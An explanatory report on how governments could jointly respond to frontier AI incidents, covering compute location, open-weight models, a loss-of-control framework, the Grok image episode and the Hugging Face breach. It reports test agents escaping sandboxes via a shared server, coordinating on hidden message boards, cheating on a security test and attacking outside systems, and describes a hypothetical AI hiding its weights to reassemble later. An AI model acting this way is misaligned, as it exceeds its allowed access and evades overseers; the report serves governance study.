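# How joint international responses to frontier AI incidents depend on where compute and developers are located

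## What a joint response requires and which states hold the means

A frontier AI incident is an event in which one of the most capable AI systems causes serious harm, or nearly does, through malfunction, misuse or action its developer did not authorise. Such incidents easily cross borders. A company in one country can train a model, run it on rented machines in a second and sell it in many others, and an incident may then harm people whose government had no part in any of those decisions. Some incidents begin before a model reaches the public. In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face.

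A joint response is action that two or more governments have agreed on. Governments can also act separately on the same event, which needs no agreement. What a government can contribute in either case depends on what is within its reach. This may include the company that developed the model, the specialised chips and data centres (together called compute) that run it, the makers of those chips, and the users. A government may also have only the victims within its reach.

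### What counts as an incident

Governments do not yet share a definition of an AI incident. In 2024 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, defined it as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to harm. The harms include injury to people, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of human rights or of labour and intellectual-property law, and damage to property, communities or the environment. The OECD calls an event that could plausibly lead to such harm a hazard rather than an incident.

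The European Union's AI Act, also from 2024, defines a "serious incident" and sets a higher threshold than the OECD's definition. The term covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and any breach of EU law on fundamental rights, serious or not. A company that provides a general-purpose model with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable ones, must report a serious incident to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The OECD's definition helps officials in different countries count the same things but does not oblige anyone to act.

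The gap between the OECD and EU definitions matters most for near misses. If an AI agent escapes a test environment and reaches a hospital's server but damages nothing, the OECD would classify the event as a hazard, and the developer might not have to report it to the EU as a serious incident. Neither definition depends on how capable the system is, so a faulty tool for sorting job applications can meet both.

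### The steps of a response

Cybersecurity teams have long handled incidents in a fixed order. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) adapts that order to AI systems that escape human control: detection, verification, containment, removal of the threat, and recovery. A response among governments also needs notification, because the people who notice a problem often lack authority over it, and sanction, because somebody has to decide who answers for the damage. Verification also has to become attribution, tying the harm to a particular model and to whoever was running it.

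To detect an incident, someone has to read records of what the model did. Developers keep these records, cloud companies keep less detailed ones, and a victim sees only the damage to its own systems. Attribution requires evidence from both the victim and the developer, so when the victim's network logs are in one country and the developer's transcripts are in another, neither government can attribute the incident alone.

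Notification requires a reporting threshold, a recipient and a channel for reaching that recipient. The Frontier Model Forum is an association of Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes incident reporting as a formal, one-way notice from a company to an authority after a defined event. The Forum warns that if the definition is too broad, important reports will be lost among the rest, and that if the deadline assumes engineers have already found the cause, the reports will be unreliable. A joint response also depends on notification between governments, which the brief does not cover.

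The same six companies have shared information with each other on vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities under a voluntary agreement of March 2025. In May 2026 the Forum was still exploring how to share such information with governments. A few American-owned firms may therefore know of a danger before any government does, including the US government.

Containment means stopping the harm by halting a training run, shutting off a model, revoking accounts or isolating machines. It has to be done quickly, by someone who controls the relevant systems. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the developer's own technical, legal and security staff mainly lead this work, and government agencies join in serious cases. The Forum is an association of developers and has an interest in that arrangement, but its description is fair for the first few hours, when only the company's engineers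 are likely to know which process to kill. The Forum also cautions that being able to receive reports does not mean being able to act on them, which applies to any government building a hotline.

Recovery happens largely where the victims are, but the victims need to know what the system accessed or changed and whether any copy of it remains. Sanction requires jurisdiction over the company or its assets, and evidence that will stand up in court. It can wait for months, and several states can impose penalties without consulting each other. Containment cannot wait that long, and in many cases states must coordinate to achieve it.

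### Five positions

A state can be connected to an incident in five ways, often several at once. In the following invented case, each of five countries has a different connection. Suppose a Canadian company develops a frontier model and runs it in a rented data centre in Norway. The data centre uses American-designed chips, which are subject to American export rules. Firms in Brazil subscribe to the model. An agent working on a software task for the company's own engineers finds a password that was left exposed, moves beyond its assigned machines and starts overwriting patient records at a chain of hospitals in Kenya.

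Canada is the home state, whose law governs the developer. Its government has the widest reach, since an order to the company's headquarters takes effect wherever the company runs the model. With the right statute, the government can demand the agent's transcripts, halt further training and keep the model off the market until the company has fixed the fault. Without one, it can only ask the company to take these steps. Even with a statute, it can order the company to stop something only after someone has reported the problem.

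Norway is the host state because the compute is on its territory. Norwegian officials can immediately cut the building's power or network connection without consent from Canada or the company. But this would also cut off the building's other customers, of whom there may be hundreds, because officials cannot distinguish the agent's work from theirs without the developer's help. The agent may also keep running if the company hosts the model in a second country.

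The United States is the supplier state here because it controls the export of the chips. The Netherlands is also a supplier, one step further back, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing chips. A supplier state can refuse the next shipment or attach conditions to it, as Washington has done with export licences for the Gulf, but the chips already in Norway keep running. Supplier power is therefore of little use in the first hours of an incident and much more useful over the following year, when the Canadian company wants to expand.

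Brazil, a market state, can block the service for its residents, demand documents and fine the provider. The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission similar powers, including the power to order a general-purpose model off the European market. Larger markets give states more leverage, since losing European customers would cost the company more than losing Brazilian ones. But these powers don't stop an agent that is running in Norway and doing harm in Kenya.

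Kenya is the affected state. Its hospitals may notice the attack before the developer does, and they hold evidence that everyone else needs. Kenyan authorities can disconnect the hospitals, restore the records from backups, open a criminal case and ask Canadian and Norwegian police for help. They cannot shut down the AI system themselves, and they may not even know that an AI system is behind the attack or whose it is.

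In a working joint response to this case, Kenya would provide its logs, Canada would then issue its order to the company, and Norway would be ready to shut down the compute if the company stalled. The other two states could add pressure later. The response would depend on Kenyan officials knowing whom to call and on the Canadian government treating damage to Kenyan hospitals as urgent.

### Where the developers and the compute are

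In practice, the five positions are not spread so evenly. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, counts 50 notable AI models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and 5 from South Korea. "Notable" is a looser category than "frontier", so a frontier incident could probably start with a domestic developer in fewer countries than this list suggests.

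Compute is harder to count. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI development, estimated that as of May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China 15%. (A GPU cluster links large numbers of graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI work.) The estimate is based on a list of known clusters that, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the paper behind the list, covers only about 10 to 20% of global performance. The Chinese share is the least certain. Federal Reserve staff (2026), using the same data, treat the Chinese figures as a lower bound because coverage is thin and information on China's computing infrastructure is opaque.

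Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives newer figures based on a different method. It combines customs records with data on domestic production to estimate where AI chips have gone since 2022. Its database, last updated in November 2026, shows that 72% of AI compute ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. The method aims to cover the whole supply rather than a sample of sites. This is possible because one company in Taiwan, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development*, so most chips have to pass through customs on the way to their buyers. The figures measure deliveries over several years, which is not quite the same as chips in use today.

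The American share is growing. An investors' newsletter, Banyan Hill's *America's Stunning AI Advantage*, uses the same data to put it at 60 to 63% of new compute in each year from 2022 to 2024, about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. It also reports that China received some 18% of the chips by number. China's share of compute is lower, at 10%, because its chips are weaker on average.

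A third dataset lists individual large data centres. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the dataset covered more than 60 sites, operating or under construction, with about 27% of the world's deployed AI compute. China had three of the top 60. Although the three datasets have different gaps, the two that give national shares agree on the American share to within a few percentage points. The United States probably hosts roughly three-quarters of the world's AI compute and China between a tenth and a sixth, though China's share is less certain.

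The AI compute outside the United States is a small share of the world total but still a large amount. Stanford HAI puts the world total at the end of 2025 at 17.07 million H100-equivalents, a unit that measures all AI chips as multiples of Nvidia's H100. If 25% to 30% of that was outside the United States, it amounted to about four to five million. One copy of a large model runs on a few dozen such chips or fewer. The United States could therefore switch off most of the world's AI compute by itself and still leave enough abroad to run a very large number of copies.

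### Ownership and location

A map of data centres shows which state could send officials to a site, but not whose orders the operator will follow. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, record both where firms have their headquarters and where the activity takes place, across 137 elements of the supply chain. Companies headquartered in Switzerland hold nine positions, while operations in Switzerland account for one. Vietnamese companies hold one position, while operations in Vietnam account for four. Liu and Turobov caution that neither a headquarters nor operations in a country are enough on their own to establish government control.

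Ownership of compute is even more concentrated than its location. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. These companies commonly build data centers abroad. The estimate is based on Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* dataset, which covers the large majority of global AI compute.

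Developers mostly rent their compute. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of what they use. OpenAI rents chiefly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Amazon and Google. If Microsoft owned the Norwegian data centre in the invented case above, the American government could put pressure on Microsoft, even though the developer was not American and the data centre was outside the United States. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American courts can already compel American providers to hand over data they store abroad. An order to switch off a data centre on an ally's territory would be a much larger demand, and Norway might well object.

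China has the opposite mismatch, since Chinese developers use a good deal of compute located outside China. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that in 2026 they have access to the equivalent of about 1 million H100s through foreign cloud services, out of 4.6 million in all, according to *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a report by the Russian trade site ServerNews. On those figures, more than a fifth of the compute available to Chinese developers is physically under another government's jurisdiction. A host state in South-East Asia, for example, could face an incident caused by a Chinese model running on American-owned machines, with both China and the United States contacting it about the response.

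Smuggling makes China's compute even harder to count. Epoch AI estimates, with 90% confidence, that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China in breach of American export controls by the end of 2025. Its median of 660,000 would be about a third of China's compute and 3% of the world's. In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated the total by two independent methods, adding up chips and working back from what Chinese models need. Both gave about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including remote access. *How Much Compute Does China Have?* treats that figure as reliable only to within an order of magnitude, because outsiders don't know how much compute Chinese firms rent abroad or how many chips are smuggled in. This uncertainty would limit a joint response to an incident, since a government cannot ask its counterpart to isolate machines that neither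 has on a list.

### Open-weight models

Every power described so far depends on a particular party running the model. Open-weight models are not limited to one operator, because their developers have published the trained parameters, or weights, and anyone with enough compute can download them and run a private copy.

If the Canadian company had published its weights a year before the attack and a stranger had set up the agent, Canada could order the company to take the files down, but thousands of copies would remain elsewhere. The company would have no account to revoke and no transcripts to hand over, which would remove the best evidence for attribution. Norway could still close a data centre, but only if somebody could show that a harmful copy was running there. American export controls would come too late, because running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it, and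 those chips are already all over the world. Brazil would have no single provider to fine. Kenya would have only its own defences and an ordinary criminal investigation. Theft of a closed model's weights would have much the same effect.

Governments keep some leverage after a model's weights are published. The largest models need powerful hardware, and many users run them on rented machines. Epoch AI notes that the big American cloud companies all host open-weight models for their customers, and a government can tell a cloud company to cut off a customer. This helps against careless users and anyone who needs thousands of copies at once, but it does little against a patient group with a few servers of its own. The home state's main opportunity comes before publication, while the company can still decide to withhold the weights. Other governments can influence that decision only through the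 home state or through their leverage over the company's market and chip supply.

### Planning for loss of control

The hardest case for containment is a system that nobody runs on purpose. Gruetzemacher, of Wichita State University and the Transformative Futures Institute, addresses that case in a May 2026 paper, one of the few that set out what responders should do once prevention has failed. Following the 2026 International AI Safety Report, he defines it as one or more general-purpose systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. No response can work if regaining control is impossible, so for those cases he recommends only preparation that might make it possible, even if still extremely costly, such as giving power stations manual shutdown controls that no cyberattack can bypass.

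He divides the costly cases into adversarial and accidental losses of control. In an adversarial case, the system works against the people trying to stop it. In an accidental case, the AI doesn't resist, but many AI systems interact too fast for humans to oversee, or people depend on AI too heavily to switch it off. Accidental cases call for circuit breakers that trip automatically and reset quickly, like those that halt stock trading in a crash. Adversarial cases call for deliberate measures that escalate in steps, each staying in force until responders have verified that the threat is gone. The severity of the incident, graded in three classes, determines how much damage the response itself is allowed to do.

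| Class | Adversarial loss of control | Accidental loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| 0: at most one data centre affected | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, countermeasure AI | Automatic kill switches, sandboxing, human checkpoints |
| 1: significant limits on critical infrastructure | Cutting or dividing networks, denial of compute, coordinated international response | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, division of national networks, emergency controls on compute |
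| 2: widespread emergency shutdown | Shutdown of power and production, with catastrophic side effects | Simultaneous shutdowns in several jurisdictions, separation of infrastructure across borders |

Responders should move up a class only when doing so is proportionate, meaning that the incident threatens damage on about the same scale as the measure would cause. In Class 2, cutting power could disrupt food, water and medical supplies for billions of people, so the incident would have to threaten comparable harm.

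A threat can survive containment. Gruetzemacher describes an adversarial system that has hidden pieces of its weights on consumer devices, along with a small program that monitors the news and reassembles the system once governments relax their restrictions. If governments lift containment before removing the threat, responders have to start again. Governments therefore need to maintain containment together, because the first state to reconnect its networks, perhaps under pressure from its own businesses, can undo what the others sacrificed.

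The framework is preliminary. It is untested, it does not cover detection or verification, and Gruetzemacher calls its distinction between circuit breakers and escalation underdeveloped. Its definition is also narrow enough to exclude most incidents short of catastrophe. The largest omission for this report is international coordination, which the paper does not discuss even though its table relies on it from Class 1 upwards. Gruetzemacher lists this among the most significant limitations. A developer or a single host state can carry out Class 0 measures, but a "coordinated international response" and simultaneous shutdowns require several host states to act at the same time, on evidence that may belong to a developer in only one of them. The paper names no body that would convene these states or decide when the shutdown ends. Gruetzemacher writes that in a major incident with copies spread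 across many countries, any one nation would have to choose between securing the others' cooperation and violating their sovereignty.

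## How governments responded to Grok's sexualised images

In late December 2025 Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began producing very large numbers of sexualised images of real people, including children, without their consent. Users of Musk's social network X could reply to someone's photograph with an instruction such as "put her in a bikini", and Grok's account would post the altered picture in the same thread. A few users had been doing this since May. The practice spread after Grok gained an "edit image" button that worked on any picture on the platform. The button arrived just before Christmas, according to an AFP report in Antena 3's *UE interzice aplicațiile care „dezbracă” oameni*.

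Because people were misusing Grok, rather than Grok acting by itself, xAI could contain the incident with a technically simple step, switching the feature off. The United States was the home state and, because xAI's largest data centres are there, also the main host state. Nearly every other state that acted was a market state with residents among the victims.

### How many images there were

The New York Times (2026) estimated that at least 41% of Grok's posts, or 1.8 million, probably contained sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaigning non-profit, also counted images of men and children, and estimated that Grok made about three million sexualised images from 29 December to 8 January. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, CCDH sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok had made,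 sorted them with the help of AI and scaled up the result. It classed 12,995 of the sample, or 65%, as sexualised.

CCDH based its estimate for children on far fewer cases. Its sample contained 101 sexualised images of children, 29 of which were still public on X on 15 January, according to Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research*. CCDH scaled the 101 up to about 23,000. Even if the sample was perfectly random, a count that small could put the total off by about a fifth in either direction. CCDH also did not look at users' prompts or the original photographs, or establish who had consented, as Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes. Its totals therefore count images by how they look, and some would be legal in many countries. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s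 Digital Services Act*, writes of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material, treating the estimate as a minimum and the images' appearance as enough to classify them legally.

The research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. It found people in "minimal attire" in 53% of the images, according to Computer Weekly. The three studies counted different things, but their estimates of the share of such images fall between two-fifths and two-thirds.

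Governments didn't need to be warned about the images, because Grok was posting them in public. xAI also had the prompts, so it knew more than anyone else. Yet Vergnolle found that X had left Grok out of all three annual risk reports that EU law requires from it, and X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk in one of them.

### What each government did

France began with criminal law. On 2 January two members of parliament reported the images to the Paris prosecutor, who added them to an existing inquiry into X. The offence carries up to two years in prison and a €60,000 fine, according to itmania.hu's *Franciaország nyomozást indít az AI által lemeztelenített nők deepfake-jei ügyében*. On 3 February French police and Europol searched X's Paris office, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk* (2026). Musk ignored a summons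 for questioning on 20 April. In May the prosecutor handed the case to investigating judges and asked them to place Musk, the former X chief executive Linda Yaccarino and the companies under formal investigation. If they fail to appear, the judges can issue a warrant that has the same effect as placing them under formal investigation, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). French judges have power over X's staff and papers in Paris, and perhaps over executives who travel to Europe, but they have no direct control over Grok's servers.

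The European Commission, which enforces the EU's Digital Services Act against the largest platforms, ordered X in the second week of January to keep all its internal documents on Grok until the end of 2026, according to The Decoder's *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes*. Such an order preserves evidence but does not require the company to stop anything. Later that month the Commission opened a formal investigation into whether X had assessed and limited the risks of putting Grok on its platform. The case was still undecided when Vergnolle wrote about it on 3 December. The Commission's €120 million fine against X in late 2025 was for earlier breaches, and Satellifacts' *DSA : Bruxelles accepte les mesures correctives du réseau social X* (2026) reports that in July the Commission accepted X's plan to correct them.

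On 10 January, Indonesia became the first country to block Grok. Malaysia's communications regulator followed the next day, and the Philippines blocked it on 16 January, citing its laws against child pornography and cybercrime. The Philippines lifted its block after five days, once xAI promised to remove certain tools. Malaysia restored access on 23 January after X added safeguards, and Indonesia did so on 1 February.

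Blocking is the fastest response available to a market state. It needs no finding of guilt against the company and no help from abroad, and a government can reverse it in a day. But Indonesia's block only made Grok harder to use within Indonesia. Someone in another country could still upload a photograph of an Indonesian woman to Grok and post the result.

In Britain, the communications regulator Ofcom contacted X on 5 January, gave it four days to explain itself and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. It acted under the Online Safety Act 2023, which requires platforms to assess the risk of illegal content and remove it quickly. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to make internet providers block the site. Ofcom noted in its announcement that the Act protects people in the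 UK and does not oblige platforms to restrict users elsewhere (Mann, 2026, *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*).

The Act also misses some chatbots that deal with one user at a time, although it covers AI images that people share with each other on X, as Mondaq's *Ofcom's Investigations Into AI Platforms* (2026) explains. Ofcom therefore could not investigate the creation of illegal images in the separate Grok app. Nine months later the case against X was still open, with no provisional finding, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). Ofcom had set aside the part of the case about children seeing pornography because X had fixed a fault in its age checks, and was concentrating on illegal content.

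India demanded compliance reports from X. Brazil's chief prosecutor gave X five days to stop Grok producing sexualised content or face legal action. Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* reports both demands but mentions no penalty in either country. The demands had force because of the action India and Brazil could take against X's business within their borders. Japan was in a weaker position because its AI law contains no penalties and its government could only make requests. Canada's Privacy Commissioner found in June that Grok had broken Canadian privacy law.

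California's position was different because xAI had its headquarters there. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation on 14 January and sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter, a demand to stop that usually comes before a lawsuit. Californian courts have jurisdiction over the company itself, so they could in principle order a change to Grok and not just a block for local users. Only Virginia and Oregon had sued by late November. Their attorneys general filed separate complaints against SpaceX, which had by then absorbed xAI, and accused it of presenting Grok as safe, according to Libnanews' *Grok*. The company condemned the images, and no court had ruled on the complaints.

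### Compliance country by country

X made its first change on 9 January, limiting image generation by Grok's account to paying subscribers. The edit button and the separate app remained open to everyone. On 14 January, X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes. It also announced geoblocking, which switches off a feature for users who appear to be in particular countries.

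Accounts differ on where the editing ban applied. Crowell & Moring's *UK Regulators Move to Curb AI Nudification Tools* describes a ban for all users, but only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal". RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images* treats the geoblock as an additional step, which would make the editing ban worldwide. In either case, the ban did not work completely. *UK regulator reviews X’s compliance as Grok faces new restrictions* (2026) reports that Reuters had found Grok still making sexualised images even when users said the people in them had not consented.

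Geoblocking is the likely response when only market states apply pressure. Each can threaten the company with fines or the loss of its users in that country, and the cheapest way to remove the threat is to obey the law there and leave the product unchanged elsewhere. Companies sometimes adopt the strictest country's rules worldwide, usually because running two versions would cost more than running one. That reason didn't apply here, because filtering users by the location of their internet connection costs very little. In countries that made no demand, Grok's behaviour depended on what American law required and what xAI chose to do.

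Britain's later dealings with the company followed the same pattern. Ofcom reported in October that SpaceXAI, as xAI is now called, had stopped people with UK internet addresses from making or viewing pornographic images in the separate Grok app. It had also barred its "companion" chatbots from sexually explicit conversations with UK users. These restrictions protect children in Britain from seeing such material, but they do much less to protect a British woman if someone in another country alters her picture.

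### The position of the United States government

The US government had jurisdiction over the company, its engineers and its main computers, but the State Department defended X against governments that were considering restricting it. Sarah Rogers, the under secretary for public diplomacy, said in January that "nothing is off the table" if Britain banned X, according to the Washington Examiner's *US issues stark warning to UK over potential ban of Musk’s X*. Techdirt's *State Department Threatens UK Over Grok Investigation* quotes her more fully, including her statement that the American response would depend on what Ofcom decided. The Independent's *US warns UK against ‘Russia-style’ ban on Musk’s X* reports that she also compared the proposed ban to Russia's.

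The more specific threats are less certain. The Telegraph reported that the State Department was considering a travel ban on British officials. It also quoted an unnamed source on plans to question or subpoena Ofcom staff who entered the United States, and Eastern Eye repeated the quote. It is hard to tell whether any of this changed British policy. On 14 January the prime minister, Keir Starmer, told Parliament that X was acting to comply with British law, which removed the most urgent reason for a ban before Ofcom had to decide whether to seek one. Ofcom kept its investigation open. The published threats also concerned a ban on X as a whole, whereas Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked only Grok.

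Vergnolle writes that the EU has also come under intense American pressure to scale back enforcement of the Digital Services Act. That pressure could explain the Commission's long silence on Grok, but so could ordinary slowness, since the earlier case against X took about two years.

In the US Congress, three Democratic senators asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores, though the companies were free to refuse. A Republican representative, Anna Paulina Luna, called for sanctions on Britain if it banned X. The New York Times listed the United States among the countries where authorities had begun investigations, but Just Security's list includes only two American actions, the senators' letter and one from California, neither of which came from the federal executive.

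Federal law covered part of the problem. The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones, and since May 2026 platforms have had to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. American companies must also report child sexual abuse material they find to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which passes reports to police in the United States and abroad. In a lawsuit against one of its users, xAI said that it had sent the centre 73,604 reports in 2026 and suspended 52,222 accounts, and that at least 244 arrests had followed. Phonandroid's *xAI, la startup IA d'Elon Musk, porte plainte contre un utilisateur* gives these figures, which nobody seems to have checked. If they are roughly right, an international channel for reporting child sexual abuse material was already in heavy use. But it deals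 with individual users and their files, and does not control what a chatbot can generate.

### Missing channels or missing will

Just Security calls the episode a failure of infrastructure, not of political will. It says major jurisdictions responded within days and child sexual abuse material is not protected speech anywhere, so governments agreed that something was wrong and lacked only a fast way to act together. It proposes, among other remedies, a rapid response network among national AI safety institutes.

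The closest thing to such a channel is the 24/7 network of the Budapest Convention, a 2001 cybercrime treaty. Each member state runs a contact point, so that investigators in one country can quickly ask another to preserve computer data before someone deletes it. Just Security notes that only parties to the convention can use the network, and only for certain kinds of law enforcement. India, for example, has not joined. The Paris prosecutor could have asked for American help in preserving xAI's records. The network would have been little use to Ofcom, which was enforcing a regulatory duty, or to Indonesia, which wanted a different product. The treaty also allows for some differences between countries' speech laws. When the United States ratified it, it agreed to criminalise realistic simulated images of minors only as far as its constitution allows.

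Just Security's diagnosis fits the market states much better than the United States. A hotline would have alerted the US government to images that anyone could already see on X, and the State Department would presumably have given the same answer it gave on television. Just Security proposes agreements that would oblige each government to respond within its "domestic capabilities", and accepts that these vary with political will as well as legal culture. It also suggests a minimum duty that every signatory could meet, but one that the present American administration would accept might not require changing Grok.

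The case was also harder than Just Security suggests. By CCDH's figures, fewer than 1% of the sexualised images showed children. Most of the rest showed adults in bikinis or similar clothing, and countries set different legal limits on such pictures. Canadian MPs could not fully agree among themselves. In the spring they extended a bill on sexual deepfakes to cover "nearly nude" images, then rejected a further extension to sexualised or humiliating ones. In the United States, the free-speech group FIRE called a ban on X a grave mistake and compared X and Grok to printing presses. An incident channel would let governments share evidence about these pictures, but they would still disagree about which ones are illegal.

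Separate national measures also achieved more than Just Security credited them with in February. X changed Grok twice within two weeks of the first government complaints, and made further changes for the three Asian countries that had blocked it. Because so many governments were pressing X at once, nobody can say which of them caused which change in January. The later British changes are easier to trace. Ofcom has an interest in claiming credit for them, but the company added a filter for UK internet addresses, which is hard to explain without British pressure. It did so even though Ofcom's legal power over the app was incomplete.

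The episode also led the EU to amend its AI Act. Since 2 December 2026, the amendment has banned AI systems made to produce such images and systems sold without reasonable safeguards against producing them, as the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026) describes. Enforcement may lag behind. Months before the ban began, one member state's communications regulator told Tech Policy Press that the EU had not settled how national authorities and the Commission's AI Office would divide enforcement (*EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers But Enforcement Remains Unclear*).

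Better channels could have helped the market states bargain together. The EU, Britain, India, Brazil and the three Asian countries that blocked Grok have far more users together than any of them has alone, and they could have agreed to keep up their restrictions until xAI changed Grok for everyone. Instead, those three Asian countries each restored access once they were satisfied with xAI's assurances, which let the company settle with them one at a time. A common position would have required a quick way to consult and governments willing to keep a popular service blocked for the sake of people in other countries. Britain would also have had to risk the State Department acting on its warning.

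## How the United States responded to the attack on Hugging Face

Agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026. Both companies are headquartered in the United States, which made it both the home state and the main affected state. The US government could question staff and demand records at both companies without asking another country for help. Even so, the two companies contained the attack by themselves, and the White House did not demand reports of such incidents until October.

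### How the agents reached Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. To measure the models' full ability, it had switched off some of the safeguards used in its public models. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no open route to the internet, but the sandboxes shared an internal server that supplied software packages. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents in earlier training runs had learned in May to leave one another notes on that server and to reach the internet through it.

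OpenAI had several chances to stop this. One of its teams saw some of the behaviour in late May. On 27 June an alert led security staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the server as a message board, but the staff on call saw no need to stop the run. The server crashed under the agents' traffic on 4 July. OpenAI took it offline, revoked the agents' access and restarted the tests on 7 July. OpenAI writes in its technical report that the leaders of the response did not yet know about the message board or see why it mattered.

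By 8 July the agents had built a new board. METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, later sent two researchers to OpenAI, along with one from Redwood Research, another safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents on the main board between 8 and 13 July, out of tens of thousands OpenAI had launched. Those on the board exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

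The agents were trying to pass their test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents soon worked out the answers by cheating, but wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would also check how they had found them. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Hugging Face has described the intrusion as an attempt to get the answers to a security test, according to SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*. Neither account attributes the attack to hostility toward Hugging Face. Some of the agents noted in their reasoning that the company was outside their task but continued the attack.

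The attackers ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. SGGP reports that they also opened five customer datasets. Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered the public models that other developers download. Altering those models could have spread the damage to many more countries.

### Who stopped the attack

Hugging Face detected the intruders with its own monitoring, closed the route they had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. The company wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack and that it did not know which model the system used. It had also reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

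Investigators at Hugging Face, an American company, first tried to analyse the attackers' logs with commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The investigators then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on their own machines to work out what an American model had done to the company. A hospital or ministry investigating a similar attack could be blocked by the same filters, and might not have the hardware to run a large model itself.

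Hugging Face's measures did not shut down the agents, because OpenAI was still running them. From 13 to 19 July, agents gradually gained access to OpenAI's own research network and took full control of one group of machines. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. On 19 July, an alert about unusual activity inside OpenAI led its engineers to begin stopping the tests. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials and had come across the name of OpenAI's package server in its own inquiry.

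The two companies needed evidence from both sides to establish whose agents had carried out the attack, and they combined it within a day of OpenAI finding the credentials. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that OpenAI announced its role on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's disclosure. The exchange was quick because OpenAI was already a Hugging Face customer and each company had a security team that knew what to ask the other. A foreign victim without those contacts might have waited much longer to learn whose agents were responsible.

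OpenAI took another nine days to shut everything down. It blocked ExploitGym and cut its research machines' network access on 20 July, and by 23 July it had shut down work with the model family behind most of the attack. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model responsible. It found one more version still running and shut that down on 29 July. OpenAI's account of these steps mentions its own staff and outside firms, including the security company CrowdStrike, but no government order.

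### Anthropic's breaches and the companies' pauses

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during badly configured security tests, some dating back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) identifies the models as Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal Anthropic model. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Again the developer, rather than a regulator, contained the incidents. Anthropic halted its external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its report *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

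In August, OpenAI also announced a two-week pause in part of the training of its latest models, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In late September it paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India attributed this pause to an agent that had got past a network filter on 20 September, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI then shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

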